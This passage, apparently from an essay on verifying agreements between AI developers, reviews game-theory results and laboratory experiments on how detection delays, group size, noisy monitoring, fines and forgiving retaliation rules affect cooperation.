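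The entry times follow the last column closely, which supports the idea from the previous section that people weigh the risk of trusting someone who may not cooperate. But Calford and Oprea made this comparison after seeing the results. They also tested a rule called minimax regret, under which a player picks the option that minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. The rule predicted their own data well and fitted Friedman and Oprea's prisoner's dilemma results almost exactly. Because quite different accounts of how people reason predict nearly the same pattern, the evidence for the pattern is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of it.

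### Larger groups

An agreement between AI developers would probably involve more than two of them, and fast responses promote cooperation less in groups than in pairs. Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2014), in *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment*, studied groups of four playing for ten minutes. Each member had 25 tokens to keep or put into a common fund. Each token in the fund became 1.2 tokens, split equally among the four, so the contributor got back only 0.3. In one version, players could adjust their contributions continuously and see each other's changes immediately. In another, they chose once a minute.

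Without communication, the median contribution was about 4 tokens out of 25 in continuous time, about 3 more than with one-minute steps. Contributions declined over time in both versions. When members could chat freely, the median was the full 25 tokens in continuous time and about 11 with one-minute steps. A menu of ready-made messages, such as asking the green player to contribute less, made no significant difference. Each version had only five or six groups, so the effect sizes are uncertain, but the difference between the two chat versions was statistically significant.

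Oprea and colleagues attribute the weak effect of speed without chat to difficulty coordinating. In a pair, a player who briefly switches to cooperation is clearly inviting the partner to follow. In a group of four, each of the others may think the invitation is meant for someone else, or wait to see who moves first. To punish a defector, the others must also agree on when and how strongly to respond.

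If one member refused to contribute, the other three lost money by cooperating among themselves, because each token one of them contributed returned only 0.9 tokens to the three together. The chat records fit this, since agreements among three members usually collapsed. Of the six groups that could chat in continuous time, three reached agreements among all four members and kept them to the end. With one-minute steps, groups made only three such agreements before the late stages and broke two of them.

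This game had more players than the prisoner's dilemma and also let them choose any level of contribution. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) separated these two differences in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*. They ran continuous-time games with groups of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, which ended at random after an average of 60 seconds. They kept the payoffs for everyone cooperating, everyone defecting, defecting alone and cooperating alone the same for every group size, so the incentive to defect on a fully cooperating group was no stronger in a group of nine than in a pair.

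Cooperation still fell steadily with group size, from an average of 57 percent in pairs to 13 percent in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three cooperated more as they gained experience, but groups of four or more did not, and they almost entirely stopped cooperating within the first minute of play.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to players' doubt about whether the others will cooperate. If each of the others is 80 percent likely to cooperate, the chance that all of them will is 80 percent in a pair but only 17 percent in a group of nine. They extended the even-odds threshold to larger groups by assuming that each of the others is equally likely to play the trigger strategy or constant defection. The table shows the results of their formula for the mildest of their three payoff sets, expressed as a delay.

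| Group size | Chance that all the others cooperate, at even odds | Longest delay that keeps cooperation an equilibrium | Longest delay at which cooperating is the better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 42 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 3 | 25% | 42 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 4 | 12.5% | 42 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 6 | 3% | 42 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| 9 | 0.4% | 42 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

Martínez-Martínez and Normann assume the delay is a tenth of a second, the interval between the computer's readings, which would make cooperation the better choice for every group size. But if players needed around 0.6 seconds to react, as Friedman and Oprea's did, groups of nine were too slow. Groups of four were well within the limit and still did badly, so the threshold explains the direction of the effect better than its size. Players in the larger groups could also see how many members were defecting but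 not which ones.

In other sessions, players used a slider to set any level of cooperation, rather than choosing between cooperating and defecting. Cooperation was markedly lower, even in groups of two and three. Players could have started with a little cooperation and raised it as the others followed, but too few were willing to raise their level first.

That result conflicts with Axelrod's advice to divide large bargains into small steps. This may be because the slider let players choose how much to cooperate without agreeing on a sequence, whereas the stages of the Sinai withdrawal specified what each side would do next. A limit on the speed of AI development would also allow partial compliance, so the agreement would need to define clearly what counts as a breach.

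### Which delay changed

Finer steps shortened the action period and the detection delay together, as in other games played in rounds. Both were 7.5 seconds in Friedman and Oprea's eight-step game and one minute in the slower version of the public-goods game. These experiments therefore cannot show how people would behave if they saw a defection at once but had to wait before responding, or if they could respond at any time but learned of the defection late. Friedman and Oprea suggested future experiments in which a switch takes effect only after a lag, or in which players are temporarily locked into an action.

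Calford and Oprea came closer to isolating the decision delay. In their running-clock games, each player saw the rival's entry immediately and could enter at any moment, so the remaining delay was the players' reaction time. They varied reaction time only relative to the length of the game, and the longer games also gave players more time to think before anyone entered.

In *A laboratory study of voluntary public goods provision with imperfect monitoring*, Cason and Khan (1999) delayed only the information that players received. Over 17 sessions, they compared groups that regularly learned of each other's contributions to a public good with groups that learned of them only every six periods. Some groups could also talk face to face. More frequent information did not raise contributions in groups that could not talk. Groups that could talk contributed much more, even when the information came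 late.

This result need not count against the idea that faster detection promotes cooperation, because detection deters defection only if someone will respond to it. Oprea and colleagues found that groups without communication cooperated little even when they could both see and respond immediately. Cason and Khan therefore show that early information is not enough for a group that has no way to organise itself. Their result provides little evidence about two parties who already have an agreement and a planned response.

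These experiments support the claim that people, especially in pairs, cooperate more when the total time between a defection and the response is short. None of them directly tests whether detecting a defection a day sooner increases cooperation as much as cutting a day between detection and response.

### Organisations, stakes and hidden actions

The players who answered a defection in 0.62 seconds each acted alone, had no evidence to assess and could respond by pressing a key. A company or government would have to establish what had happened, settle internal disagreements and perhaps persuade its partners to act together. Players in the four-person games needed to talk freely, which suggests that getting partners to act together can be a serious obstacle even when everyone sees the same facts.

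The stakes were also tiny. Some of Friedman and Oprea's players switched to defection and back before their partner could react, gaining a fraction of a cent each time. Few did this consistently, and Friedman and Oprea attribute it mostly to boredom. If each switch had been worth millions, players might have looked much harder for such openings. Friedman and Oprea's theory assumes that people will overlook small losses, but the experiments do not show whether an organisation would overlook a loss that is small as a share of its earnings but large in absolute terms.

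Most importantly, players in the continuous-time games could not hide a defection. A developer with a secret project can choose when to start it and spend money to conceal it, so the defector partly controls how long detection takes. Bigoni and colleagues limit their conclusions to activities in which participants observe each other's actions perfectly, and warn that fast play may not sustain cooperation otherwise.

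Less accurate information can also make punishment wasteful. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2012) tested this in long public-goods games where group members could pay to punish one another. Harsher punishment raised a group's net earnings when members saw contributions accurately. When they saw them imperfectly, groups with an ordinary punishment option earned less than groups with none, even in the long run. Groups with a severe option earned about as much as groups without punishment, because the gains from extra cooperation only offset the costs of punishing.

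## Why fast reactions to uncertain evidence can undermine cooperation

A quick response deters defection most reliably when each party can tell whether the other has defected. Under imperfect monitoring, a party has only signals, such as a rumour, a fall in prices or a missed target. Defection changes how likely these signals are, but they can also occur by chance, so a party may punish a partner who kept the agreement. The economists Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce worked out the losses from such mistakes, and how those losses depend on timing, in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991).

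A lower discount rate, a shorter action period and a shorter reporting delay are distinct changes that all seem to help cooperation. The reporting delay is the part of the detection delay during which evidence exists but the parties have not yet seen it.

Under perfect monitoring, lowering the discount rate, shortening the action period and shortening the reporting delay have equivalent effects, because the condition for cooperation depends only on the product of the discount rate and the total delay. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower discount rate still helps, but once the parties are patient, shortening the action period or the reporting delay makes cooperation harder.

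### The cost of false alarms

Suppose that developers A and B cannot inspect each other, and their only evidence is an occasional press report that an unnamed developer is running the banned project. False reports appear once a year on average while both comply, and reports appear three times a year if one of them defects. The likelihood ratio (ℓ), which is how many times more probable a signal is after a defection than after cooperation, is therefore 3.

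Ending the agreement after every report may be harsher than necessary. Let the developers instead end it for good with probability α after each report, using a random draw that both can see. Write λ for the yearly rate of false reports, and v for the average yearly payoff from the agreement once the risk of its ending is included. The agreement is then worth v/r today. False alarms destroy it at rate λα, so each developer loses λα·v/r a year to them, and

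v = π − λα·v/r.

If A defects, reports become ℓ times as frequent, which adds (ℓ − 1)λα·v/r to A's expected yearly loss. This deters A if it is at least as large as the defection gain:

(ℓ − 1)λα·v/r ≥ g.

The developers do best with the smallest α that meets this condition, because a larger one only makes false alarms more costly. The yearly loss to false alarms, λα·v/r, is then g/(ℓ − 1), and the best payoff is

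v = π − g/(ℓ − 1).

With π = 3 and g = 2, each developer gets 2 a year instead of 3, losing a third of the value of cooperation even though neither ever defects. The loss is larger when defection is more tempting or the signal is less informative. Once ℓ falls to 1 + g/π, or about 1.67, false alarms use up the whole payoff and cooperation fails. The loss is substantial only when the evidence is ambiguous. If the signal is a thousand times more likely after a defection, as a leaked internal plan might be, each developer loses only 0.002 a year.

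The discount rate does not appear in the formula. At r = 1, the developers must end the agreement after half of all reports, and at r = 0.1 after one in twenty. More patient developers end it less often but lose more each time, and the two effects cancel. The discount rate matters only because deterrence fails if r exceeds (ℓ − 1)λπ/g − λ, which is 2 a year here, even if every report ends the agreement.

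### Accidents and sales

Press reports, like accidents at a shared plant, become more frequent when someone cheats. Shortening the action period from a month to a day reduces the chance of a report in any one period by the same proportion whether or not someone is cheating. The likelihood ratio therefore stays at 3, and the developers can still get about 2 a year however quickly they can act.

Patient developers can do better with a longer action period. If they can change course only once a month, they can agree to consider ending the agreement only after two or more reports in the same month. Defection makes that many reports about eight times as likely, which raises the best payoff to about 2.7 at r = 0.1. With daily action periods, two reports on the same day are too rare to deter a developer with that discount rate. Waiting for a second report later in the month would also fail, because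 a developer could defect until the first report appeared and then cooperate.

Sales are the opposite kind of signal, because cheating makes them rarer. Suppose two firms run a joint venture with the same payoffs, and the venture makes 12 sales a year on average if both put in the agreed effort and 4 if one shirks. A sale cannot reasonably trigger punishment, so the firms have to treat the absence of sales as the warning. The table shows how this affects the best payoff for very patient firms.

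| Action period | Chance of no sale if both cooperate | Chance of no sale if one defects | Likelihood ratio | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.2% | 14% | 55 | 2.96 |
| 3 months | 5% | 37% | 7.4 | 2.69 |
| 1 month | 37% | 72% | 1.9 | 0.89 |
| 1 week | 79% | 93% | 1.2 | no cooperation |

Six months without a sale is strong evidence of shirking, but a week without one is normal. When the action period is shorter than about 23 days, the firms cannot sustain any cooperation with punishments that hurt both of them, no matter how patient they are. Shirking changes the frequency of accidents and of sales by the same factor of three in these examples, but only the firms that rely on sales as evidence lose all cooperation when the action period is short.

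### Holding reports back

A longer reporting delay can help cooperation even when the parties can change their actions every period. Take two very patient partners with π = 1 and g = 0.5, whose joint work fails in 10 percent of periods if both cooperate and in 12 percent if one defects. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so if they see each result immediately, the loss from false alarms would be 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 per period. This exceeds the whole payoff of 1, so they cannot cooperate.

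Now suppose an outsider keeps the results and releases them every third period. The partners consider ending the agreement only if all three periods failed. That happens with a chance of 0.1 percent if both cooperate throughout, and 0.12 percent if one partner defects in one of the periods. The ratio is still 1.2, so deterring a single defection still costs 2.5 in false alarms. But the partners now bear this cost once every three periods instead of in each one. With reports every T periods, the best payoff under this rule is

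v = π − g/(T(ℓ − 1)).

Reports every second period are still too frequent for cooperation. Each partner earns about 0.17 per period when reports come every third period, and 0.75 when they come every tenth.

One punishment can deter cheating in all three periods because each defection multiplies the risk of punishment by 1.2. A partner who defects in all three gains three times as much as one who defects once, but raises the risk by about 73% instead of 20%, which is more than three times as much. A threat just strong enough to deter one defection therefore deters several.

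Pooling also works because a partner considering defection cannot adapt to interim results. If a partner learned that the first period had succeeded, it would know that no punishment could follow this report, and it would defect in the next two periods. The partners therefore cannot get the same benefit by seeing each result as it arrives and promising to ignore it until the third period.

Pooling results into one report changes how often partners can act on evidence, without changing how often anyone gathers it. For example, inspectors could take measurements every day and publish them together each quarter. More frequent measurements would make the quarterly report more accurate, but if the inspectors published each day's measurements separately, each report would contain too little evidence to justify a response.

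This can require an unrealistic amount of patience. Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, point out that punishing only when every result in a block is bad makes punishment so rare that it has to be extremely severe. They describe Rahman's less lenient rule, which punishes once the number of bad results passes a lower threshold. The next table applies both kinds of rule to the two partners. The last column shows how long the relationship must last on average for the threat to work, if the partners discount the future only because the relationship may end.

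| Reports | Agreement at risk if | Payoff per period | Average length required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | the period failed | no cooperation | none is enough |
| Every 3rd period | all three failed | 0.17 | 15,000 periods |
| Every 10th period | all ten failed | 0.75 | 33 billion periods |
| Every 10th period | five or more failed | 0.45 | 7,500 periods |

If a period is one day, a payoff of 0.75 requires partners to expect to work together for about 90 million years. The five-failure rule gives 0.45 to partners who expect to work together for about 20 years. This rule gives a higher payoff than the three-period rule and requires half the patience, so the threshold can matter as much as the length of the delay.

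### Prices with constant noise

Much real evidence arrives as a steady stream of slightly informative numbers. In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied this case using two firms that want to keep output low and prices high. Neither firm sees the other's output, only a market price that depends on their total output and on random shocks. Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that as the firms can change output more often, the most they can earn by colluding approaches what they would earn by competing.

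The proof compares how fast the gain from overproducing and the false-alarm rate fall as the action period gets shorter. If the period becomes a hundred times shorter, a firm gains a hundredth as much by overproducing for one period, so the extra risk of punishment needed to deter it is also a hundredth as large. But the average price over a shorter period is noisier. The best test starts a price war when the average price falls below a cutoff, and for short periods its false-alarm rate per period falls only roughly with the square root of the period's length, in this case to about a tenth. Since there are a hundred times as many periods, the firms suffer roughly ten times as many false alarms a year. With still shorter periods, the price wars eliminate the whole gain from colluding.

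In one numerical example, firms that share the monopoly profit equally would earn 12.5 percent more than competing firms. But with a discount rate of 10 percent and 100 output decisions a year, no collusive scheme can improve on competition by more than 1.5 percent. Collusion is also difficult if firms decide very rarely, because each decision to overproduce stays profitable for so long, so the best interval between decisions lies somewhere in between.

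Collusion can fail even when the evidence is clear. Sannikov and Skrzypacz give an example in which it fails even though anyone who looked at the price could tell at once whether the firms were colluding. A long record of high prices shows that the firms have cooperated so far, but it does little to deter a firm from producing slightly more today, because one day's extra output barely affects the price.

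Firms that can act every day also cannot commit to reviewing prices every second day. After a high price on the first day, a firm can overproduce on the second without triggering a price war. After a low price, both firms would cut output to avoid a price war. Each firm can therefore overproduce on the first day, keep all the profit, and expect its rival to share the cost of raising the price again on the second.

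In this model, firms can get arbitrarily close to full collusion as they become more patient, provided the action period stays fixed. But collusion disappears if the action period shrinks while the discount rate stays the same.

### Patience relative to precision

A more general result concerns how precise monitoring has to be for parties with a given discount rate. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, measure the detectability of a defection by how far it shifts the probabilities of the signals. For a signal that is either failure or success, with failure chances p under cooperation and q after a defection, detectability is

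(q − p)²/(p(1 − p)).

For the partners with failure chances of 10 and 12 percent, it is about 0.0044 per period. Write δ for the weight of the next period relative to the present one, the parameter that Axelrod called w. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in any equilibrium, what a party could gain by defecting, averaged over the whole game, is at most

√(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the party's payoff).

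Cooperation is impossible if detectability is much smaller than 1 − δ, the share of a payoff's value lost by waiting one period. This holds even if a neutral mediator sees every signal and tells the parties only what to do. Well-timed reports can reduce the harm from false alarms, but they cannot sustain cooperation when monitoring is too imprecise for the parties' discount rate.

A small loss of precision can make cooperation much harder to sustain. Suppose a signal identifies a party's action correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. If its accuracy drops to 51 percent, detectability falls by a factor of about 100, and the parties need a per-period discount rate about 100 times lower to compensate.

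Shortening the action period, by contrast, leaves the balance unchanged. A period half as long contains half as much evidence, but parties also discount the future half as much over that period. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe very frequent action as an edge case between their two main results. The other result is that nearly every outcome at least as good as mutual defection is attainable when detectability is much larger than 1 − δ, everyone sees the same signals, and each party's actions have their own separate signal. In the edge case, the outcome depends on details such as whether the signals are accidents or sales and whether they show who cheated.

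The same balance is harder to achieve in large groups when the total amount of evidence does not grow with group size. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that cooperation is impossible when the most information that monitoring can convey per member is much smaller than the discount rate.

### Fines instead of broken agreements

The false-alarm formula assumes that punishment hurts everyone. When A and B end their agreement after a press report, both lose its benefits, including a party that did nothing wrong. If one party instead paid the other a fine, a false alarm would only move money between them.

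Suppose the two partners work on separate tasks, and each task has a 10 percent chance of failing if its owner cooperates and a 12 percent chance if its owner defects. A partner whose task fails pays the other 25. Defecting raises a partner's expected fines by 2 percent of 25, or 0.5, which just offsets the gain from defecting. Each partner pays and receives an average of 2.5 per period, so both keep the full payoff of 1, even though they see and act on every result immediately. The same partners could not cooperate at all when their only punishment was to end the agreement.

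If refusing to pay the fine would end the agreement, the partners will pay as long as they expect the agreement to last more than about 25 periods. Pooled reports required thousands of periods. But the fine is 25 times what a partner earns from cooperating for one period, and not everyone could pay it. The recipient of the fine also profits from every failure, so the recipient must not be able to cause or invent failures.

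Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed how widely this solution applies. Their main condition is that the parties can choose actions from which one party's deviation never produces the same pattern of public signals as another's. If this and some further conditions hold, sufficiently patient parties can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. Instead of paying money, a party under suspicion can compensate its partner by accepting worse terms for a while so that the partner gets better ones.

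When the evidence does not show who cheated, fines become much less useful. If A paid B after every press report, A would have a stronger reason to comply, but B would have a stronger reason to defect and cause more reports. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that in the market they model, the effects of any payment between the firms cancel out like this. Only a penalty that lowers the firms' combined profit, such as a price war or a payment to an outsider, can deter both, and false alarms then again reduce profit when neither firm has cheated.

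An international cartel in lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, faced this problem when it first tried to enforce a target price. When prices fell, European executives blamed the American producer ADM, whose representative replied that many companies could be accused. ADM was in fact overproducing, but the others could not tell that from the price. The cartel then had a trade association collect each company's sales every month, and a company that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The cartel could now judge each company on a full month of its own sales, which made it possible to identify who had cheated and compensate the others.

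In *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004) studied firms that see each other's sales but not each other's prices, as in the lysine and vitamin cartels. For a class of such markets, they found that punishing all firms equally cannot sustain any collusion, but punishments that treat firms differently can.

### What happens in the laboratory

Evdokimov and Rahman tested the effect of the reporting delay directly, with 248 students in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Periods lasted 0.15 seconds. Mutual cooperation gave each player 15 points per period and mutual defection gave each 2. A player who defected on a cooperator got 20, and the cooperator got 0. Players saw only a line on a screen, not each other's actions. In each period the line rose with probability three-quarters if both cooperated and one-half otherwise, so a fall was twice as likely after a defection.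 The formula therefore limits average payoffs to 15 − 5 = 10 points when players can respond to each movement. If they saw the line only every 100 periods, or 15 seconds, each could in theory average more than 14.5.

Players cooperated about 56 percent of the time when they saw the line move in real time, and about 10 percentage points less when they saw it in delayed blocks. The delay also lowered average payoffs from 9.9 points to 8.6. Most of the difference seems to come from the start of each match, since the delay had no significant effect among pairs that began the same way.

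Evdokimov and Rahman consider this evidence that frequent feedback has benefits that the standard theory omits. The theory describes the best available equilibrium, but players may not find it. To do so with pooled reports, they would have had to keep cooperating for 15 seconds with no sign of what the other was doing, then agree on how many falls to tolerate. Players in the real-time version also reacted more slowly than the theory assumes. Nobody can react within 0.15 seconds, so they saw several movements before responding, and a lag of just two periods raises the theoretical limit from 10 to about 13.3.

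Bigoni and colleagues varied the action period instead, from one period to three. In their market game, each firm earned 2 points per period on average if both kept output low and 0 if both kept it high. If only one firm kept output low, it lost 1 point and its rival earned 4. The average price was 6 when both cooperated and 5 when one defected, but random shocks pushed it below 5 in 22 percent of periods even when both cooperated.

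The numbers were chosen so that cooperation would be an equilibrium only at the middle speed. With two-period blocks, the best strategy is to cooperate until the average price over a block falls below about 4.8, then defect permanently. The price falls that low in about 9 percent of blocks when both firms cooperate and 40 percent when one defects. The firms would still lose nearly 30 percent of the gains from cooperation to false alarms.

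Without communication, the length of the action period made no significant difference to cooperation. Subjects cooperated 28 percent of the time with one-period blocks, 24 percent with two and 23 percent with three. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012), an earlier version of the study with a third as many sessions, had reported that cooperation held up best at the middle speed as players gained experience, but this pattern disappeared with more sessions.

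The published study also included games in which each pair could chat freely for two minutes before playing. The next table shows the results.

| Action period | Average cooperation with chat | Initial cooperation with chat | Average length of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 70% | 2.9 periods | about 10 periods |
| 2 periods | 74% | 5.9 periods | about 17 periods |
| 3 periods | 66% | 3.1 periods | about 12 periods |

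Initial cooperation, the time before anyone first defected, lasted about twice as long at the middle speed, as the theory predicts. But matches ended at random, and those at the middle speed happened to run much longer, which gave cooperation more time to last. After Bigoni and colleagues adjusted for this, the difference in initial cooperation between the middle and fastest speeds was no longer significant, and the difference between the middle and slowest speeds was only weakly significant. The same adjustment strengthened the result for average cooperation, which was 11 to 13 percentage points higher at the middle speed. Chat had a much larger effect, roughly tripling cooperation at every speed.

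A larger effect of speed would have been surprising, because the incentives hardly differed across block lengths. By the condition in the study's appendix, the strongest available threat offset about 97 percent of the gain from defecting with one-period blocks, 102 percent with two and 94 percent with three. Differences this small would have changed whether subjects cooperated only if the subjects were very sensitive to incentives.

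The chats are better evidence that people recognise the danger of reacting too fast. In the fastest version, 18.5 percent of conversations included a request or promise to wait for more evidence before punishing a low price, compared with 9.5 percent at the middle speed and 4.8 percent at the slowest. At the two faster speeds, pairs who discussed such leniency cooperated longer before the first defection.

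## How to retaliate when some defections are mistakes

The subjects who agreed to wait before punishing a low price had decided when to start retaliating. A full response rule also covers how hard to retaliate and when to stop. The trigger strategy and tit for tat both start at the first defection and differ only in when they stop. Both can do serious damage if the defection was a mistake, for example if one team at a developer misreads the agreement and trains a model past the limit.

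### One mistake under four rules

Suppose both developers play tit for tat in yearly rounds, and A defects by mistake after a run of cooperation. In the next round B retaliates, while A cooperates again because B had cooperated. In the following round A retaliates for B's retaliation, while B cooperates because A had. They now take turns defecting, and each earns an average of 2 a year instead of 3.

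Only another mistake can end this alternation. If the party due to defect cooperates by accident, mutual cooperation returns, but if the other party defects by accident, both keep defecting until a further mistake. Over a very long relationship, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half taking turns defecting and a quarter in mutual defection, for an average payoff of 1.75. Rarer mistakes do not raise this average, because each stretch of defection then lasts longer.

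Three variants of tit for tat avoid the trap:

- Generous tit for tat lets some defections pass at random. The version that Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* forgives 30 percent of them.
- Contrite tit for tat keeps track of who defected without cause. A party that did so accepts one round of retaliation and does not answer it.
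- Tit for two tats defects only after two defections in a row.

The table shows what happens if both developers use the same rule and A defects by mistake in round 1. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with A's action first.

| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Generous, if A forgives B's retaliation | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
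| Contrite | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Tit for two tats | D, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |

A rule that recovers easily from mistakes may also be easy to exploit. The next table shows the pair's combined loss from one mistake and what a deliberate cheat would earn per year in the long run, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

| Rule | Pair's average loss from one mistake | Cheat's payoff from always defecting | Cheat's payoff from defecting every second year |
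|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2 a year until the next mistake | 0 | 2 |
| Generous (30 percent) | 6.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Contrite | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Tit for two tats | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A constant defector gets 1.5 a year if B is generous, half of what it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, B could forgive up to half of all defections and still deter a patient A, because A gains 2 by defecting once and loses 4 in a year of retaliation.

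A cheat gains no more against contrite tit for tat than against ordinary tit for tat. However, contrite tit for tat works only if both parties know who defected first. If a false report persuades B that A defected, A will see B's retaliation as unprovoked and retaliate in turn, and the cycle of alternating retaliation returns. Contrition therefore suits accidental defections that a developer can recognise as its own.

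A worse problem with tit for two tats is that a player who defects every second year does better than one who always cooperates. A harsher punishment would not help, because this pattern never triggers it. B could deter this by sometimes responding to a single defection.

*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) derives a rule of this kind for strangers who see a few of each other's past actions. People cooperate if they see no defections, defect with some probability if they see one, and defect if they see two or more. In the model, this is essentially the only way to sustain full cooperation when a few people follow fixed habits regardless of the payoffs. It works only if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. The two developers' payoffs don't meet this condition, because A gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

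Heller and Mohlin also found that cooperation becomes possible in any prisoner's dilemma if people see only how a partner treated others who cooperated, because nobody then gets a bad record for justified retaliation. Contrite tit for tat similarly distinguishes justified retaliation from unprovoked defection.

### What people do when mistakes are common

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied which rules people use in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with mistakes. They recruited 384 subjects at Harvard. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 7/8. The computer reversed each chosen action with a known probability of 1/8, 1/16 or zero, depending on the session. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own action, but they saw only the action their partner ended up playing, not the one the partner had chosen.

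A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8. When the benefit was 5, the payoffs matched the developers' except that a player who cooperated with a defector lost 2 points instead of 1. At the highest error rate, subjects cooperated 32 percent of the time when the benefit was 3, a level at which constant defection is the only equilibrium, and 49 to 61 percent of the time when the benefit was larger.

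The next table shows how the error rate changed behaviour when the benefit was 8. The strategy shares are statistical estimates from each session's last four matches.

| | No errors | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall cooperation | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after breaking it off | 19% | 47% | 32% |
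| Share playing tit for tat | 14% | 4% | 7% |
| Share waiting for two or three defections in a row, then retaliating once | 0% | 66% | 29% |
| Share always defecting | 7% | 5% | 23% |

Mistakes made people more lenient and more forgiving. Many subjects said afterwards that they had ignored a first defection because they took it for an error. It is less clear why they were more lenient at the lower error rate than at the higher one, and Fudenberg and colleagues leave this open.

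To see which strategies earned the most points, they simulated each one against the estimated mix of strategies that subjects used. The table gives the expected points per match when 1 in 8 actions went wrong.

| Strategy | Benefit 3 | Benefit 4 | Benefit 5 | Benefit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Trigger strategy | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Tit for tat | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
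| Defect permanently after three bad rounds in a row | 1.8 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 29.2 |
| Tit for two tats | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Defect twice after two defections in a row | 1.9 | 8.9 | 14.7 | 29.6 |

Where cooperation was most valuable, the mistake that hurt earnings was punishing permanently after one defection. Tit for tat, which is forgiving but not lenient, earned almost as much as the strategies that were both. So did waiting for three bad rounds before defecting permanently, which is lenient but not forgiving. The matches lasted only about eight rounds on average, so alternating retaliation had little time to reduce earnings, and leniency might matter more in a longer relationship.

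The lenient strategies also did well because few people tried to exploit them. Tit for two tats is not an equilibrium in any of these games, since alternating between defection and cooperation beats it, but almost nobody alternated. In the games with the two largest benefits, defecting first and then playing tit for two tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy in use, but subjects rarely did this. A company with a lot to gain would probably search harder for ways to exploit leniency.

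Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in 2016, according to FORRT's entry in an atlas of replication attempts.

### When to retaliate at once

Axelrod advised responding promptly, but his tournaments had no accidental defections, so his advice doesn't necessarily contradict these results. Even without such accidents, his tournaments gave mixed results on leniency. Tit for two tats would have won the first if anybody had entered it, but it came 24th in the second because some other entries tested their opponents for leniency and exploited it.

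Whether to wait for a second defection before retaliating depends largely on how likely the first was to be deliberate. Suppose one partner in ten always tries to defect and the rest always try to cooperate. If 1 in 8 actions goes wrong, a partner who defects in the first round has only a 44 percent chance of being a real defector. After a second defection in a row, the chance rises to 84 percent. If only 1 in 1,000 actions goes wrong, the chance is 99 percent after a single defection, so there is little reason to wait for another.

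Waiting also gives a real defector more time to profit. If reports arrive every six months, a developer that waits for two bad ones responds after a year, which exceeds the 11-month limit for the two developers at r = 1. With monthly reports, it could wait for three bad ones and still respond within three months. Faster detection can therefore let a developer be lenient without exceeding the limit, provided that each monthly report is informative enough to count.

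A party could also estimate the other's intentions instead of counting defections. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* describes a 2025 program that does this and sustained cooperation over a wider range of games and error rates than earlier strategies.

### A rule found by machine learning

Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards, to search for better rules based on the previous two rounds. They had 49 learning programs play 20-round games against one another and against 49 fixed programs, which used seven known strategies. Every player's first action was random. Each learning program was rewarded for its own payoffs, with a bonus for outscoring its opponent.

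The rule that emerged copies the opponent's last action, with two exceptions:

- In the second round, it cooperates if it cooperated in the first and the opponent defected.
- After two rounds of mutual defection, it cooperates.

Su and colleagues then added the rule to a simulated population with 15 other strategies, in which players tended to imitate those who earned more. The rule displaced all of them and raised the average payoff from 2.900 to 2.938 (full cooperation pays 3).

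Much of this success probably comes from recovering after a bad start. First actions were random, so half the games opened with one player cooperating and the other defecting, and a quarter opened with both defecting. Two tit-for-tat players never recover from either opening, and the exceptions deal with these two cases.

They do not deal with a mistake later in the game. The supplement to *Exploring Dominant Strategies in Evolutionary Games*, an earlier version of the study, lists the rule's choice in every situation. If two players follow that list, one mistake after the second round leads them into the same alternating retaliation as tit for tat. A second mistake ends the retaliation, either immediately or after two rounds of mutual defection. Against a constant defector, the rule cooperates every third round, which would give the defector 1.67 a year with the developers' payoffs.

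The rule still took over the population when 1 percent of actions went wrong, but at 5 percent it shared the population with generous tit for tat. With 1 percent errors, about two-thirds of 20-round games contain no mistake by either player, compared with 13 percent of games with 5 percent errors. The 1 percent test is therefore weak evidence of how well the rule copes with errors.

### Waiting until everyone has the evidence

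Retaliation can look like an unprovoked defection if parties learn of a breach at different times. Suppose developer A defects in January, and developer B finds out in February and retaliates in March. If a third developer, C, does not learn of A's defection until April, C will see only B's breach in March and may punish B for it.

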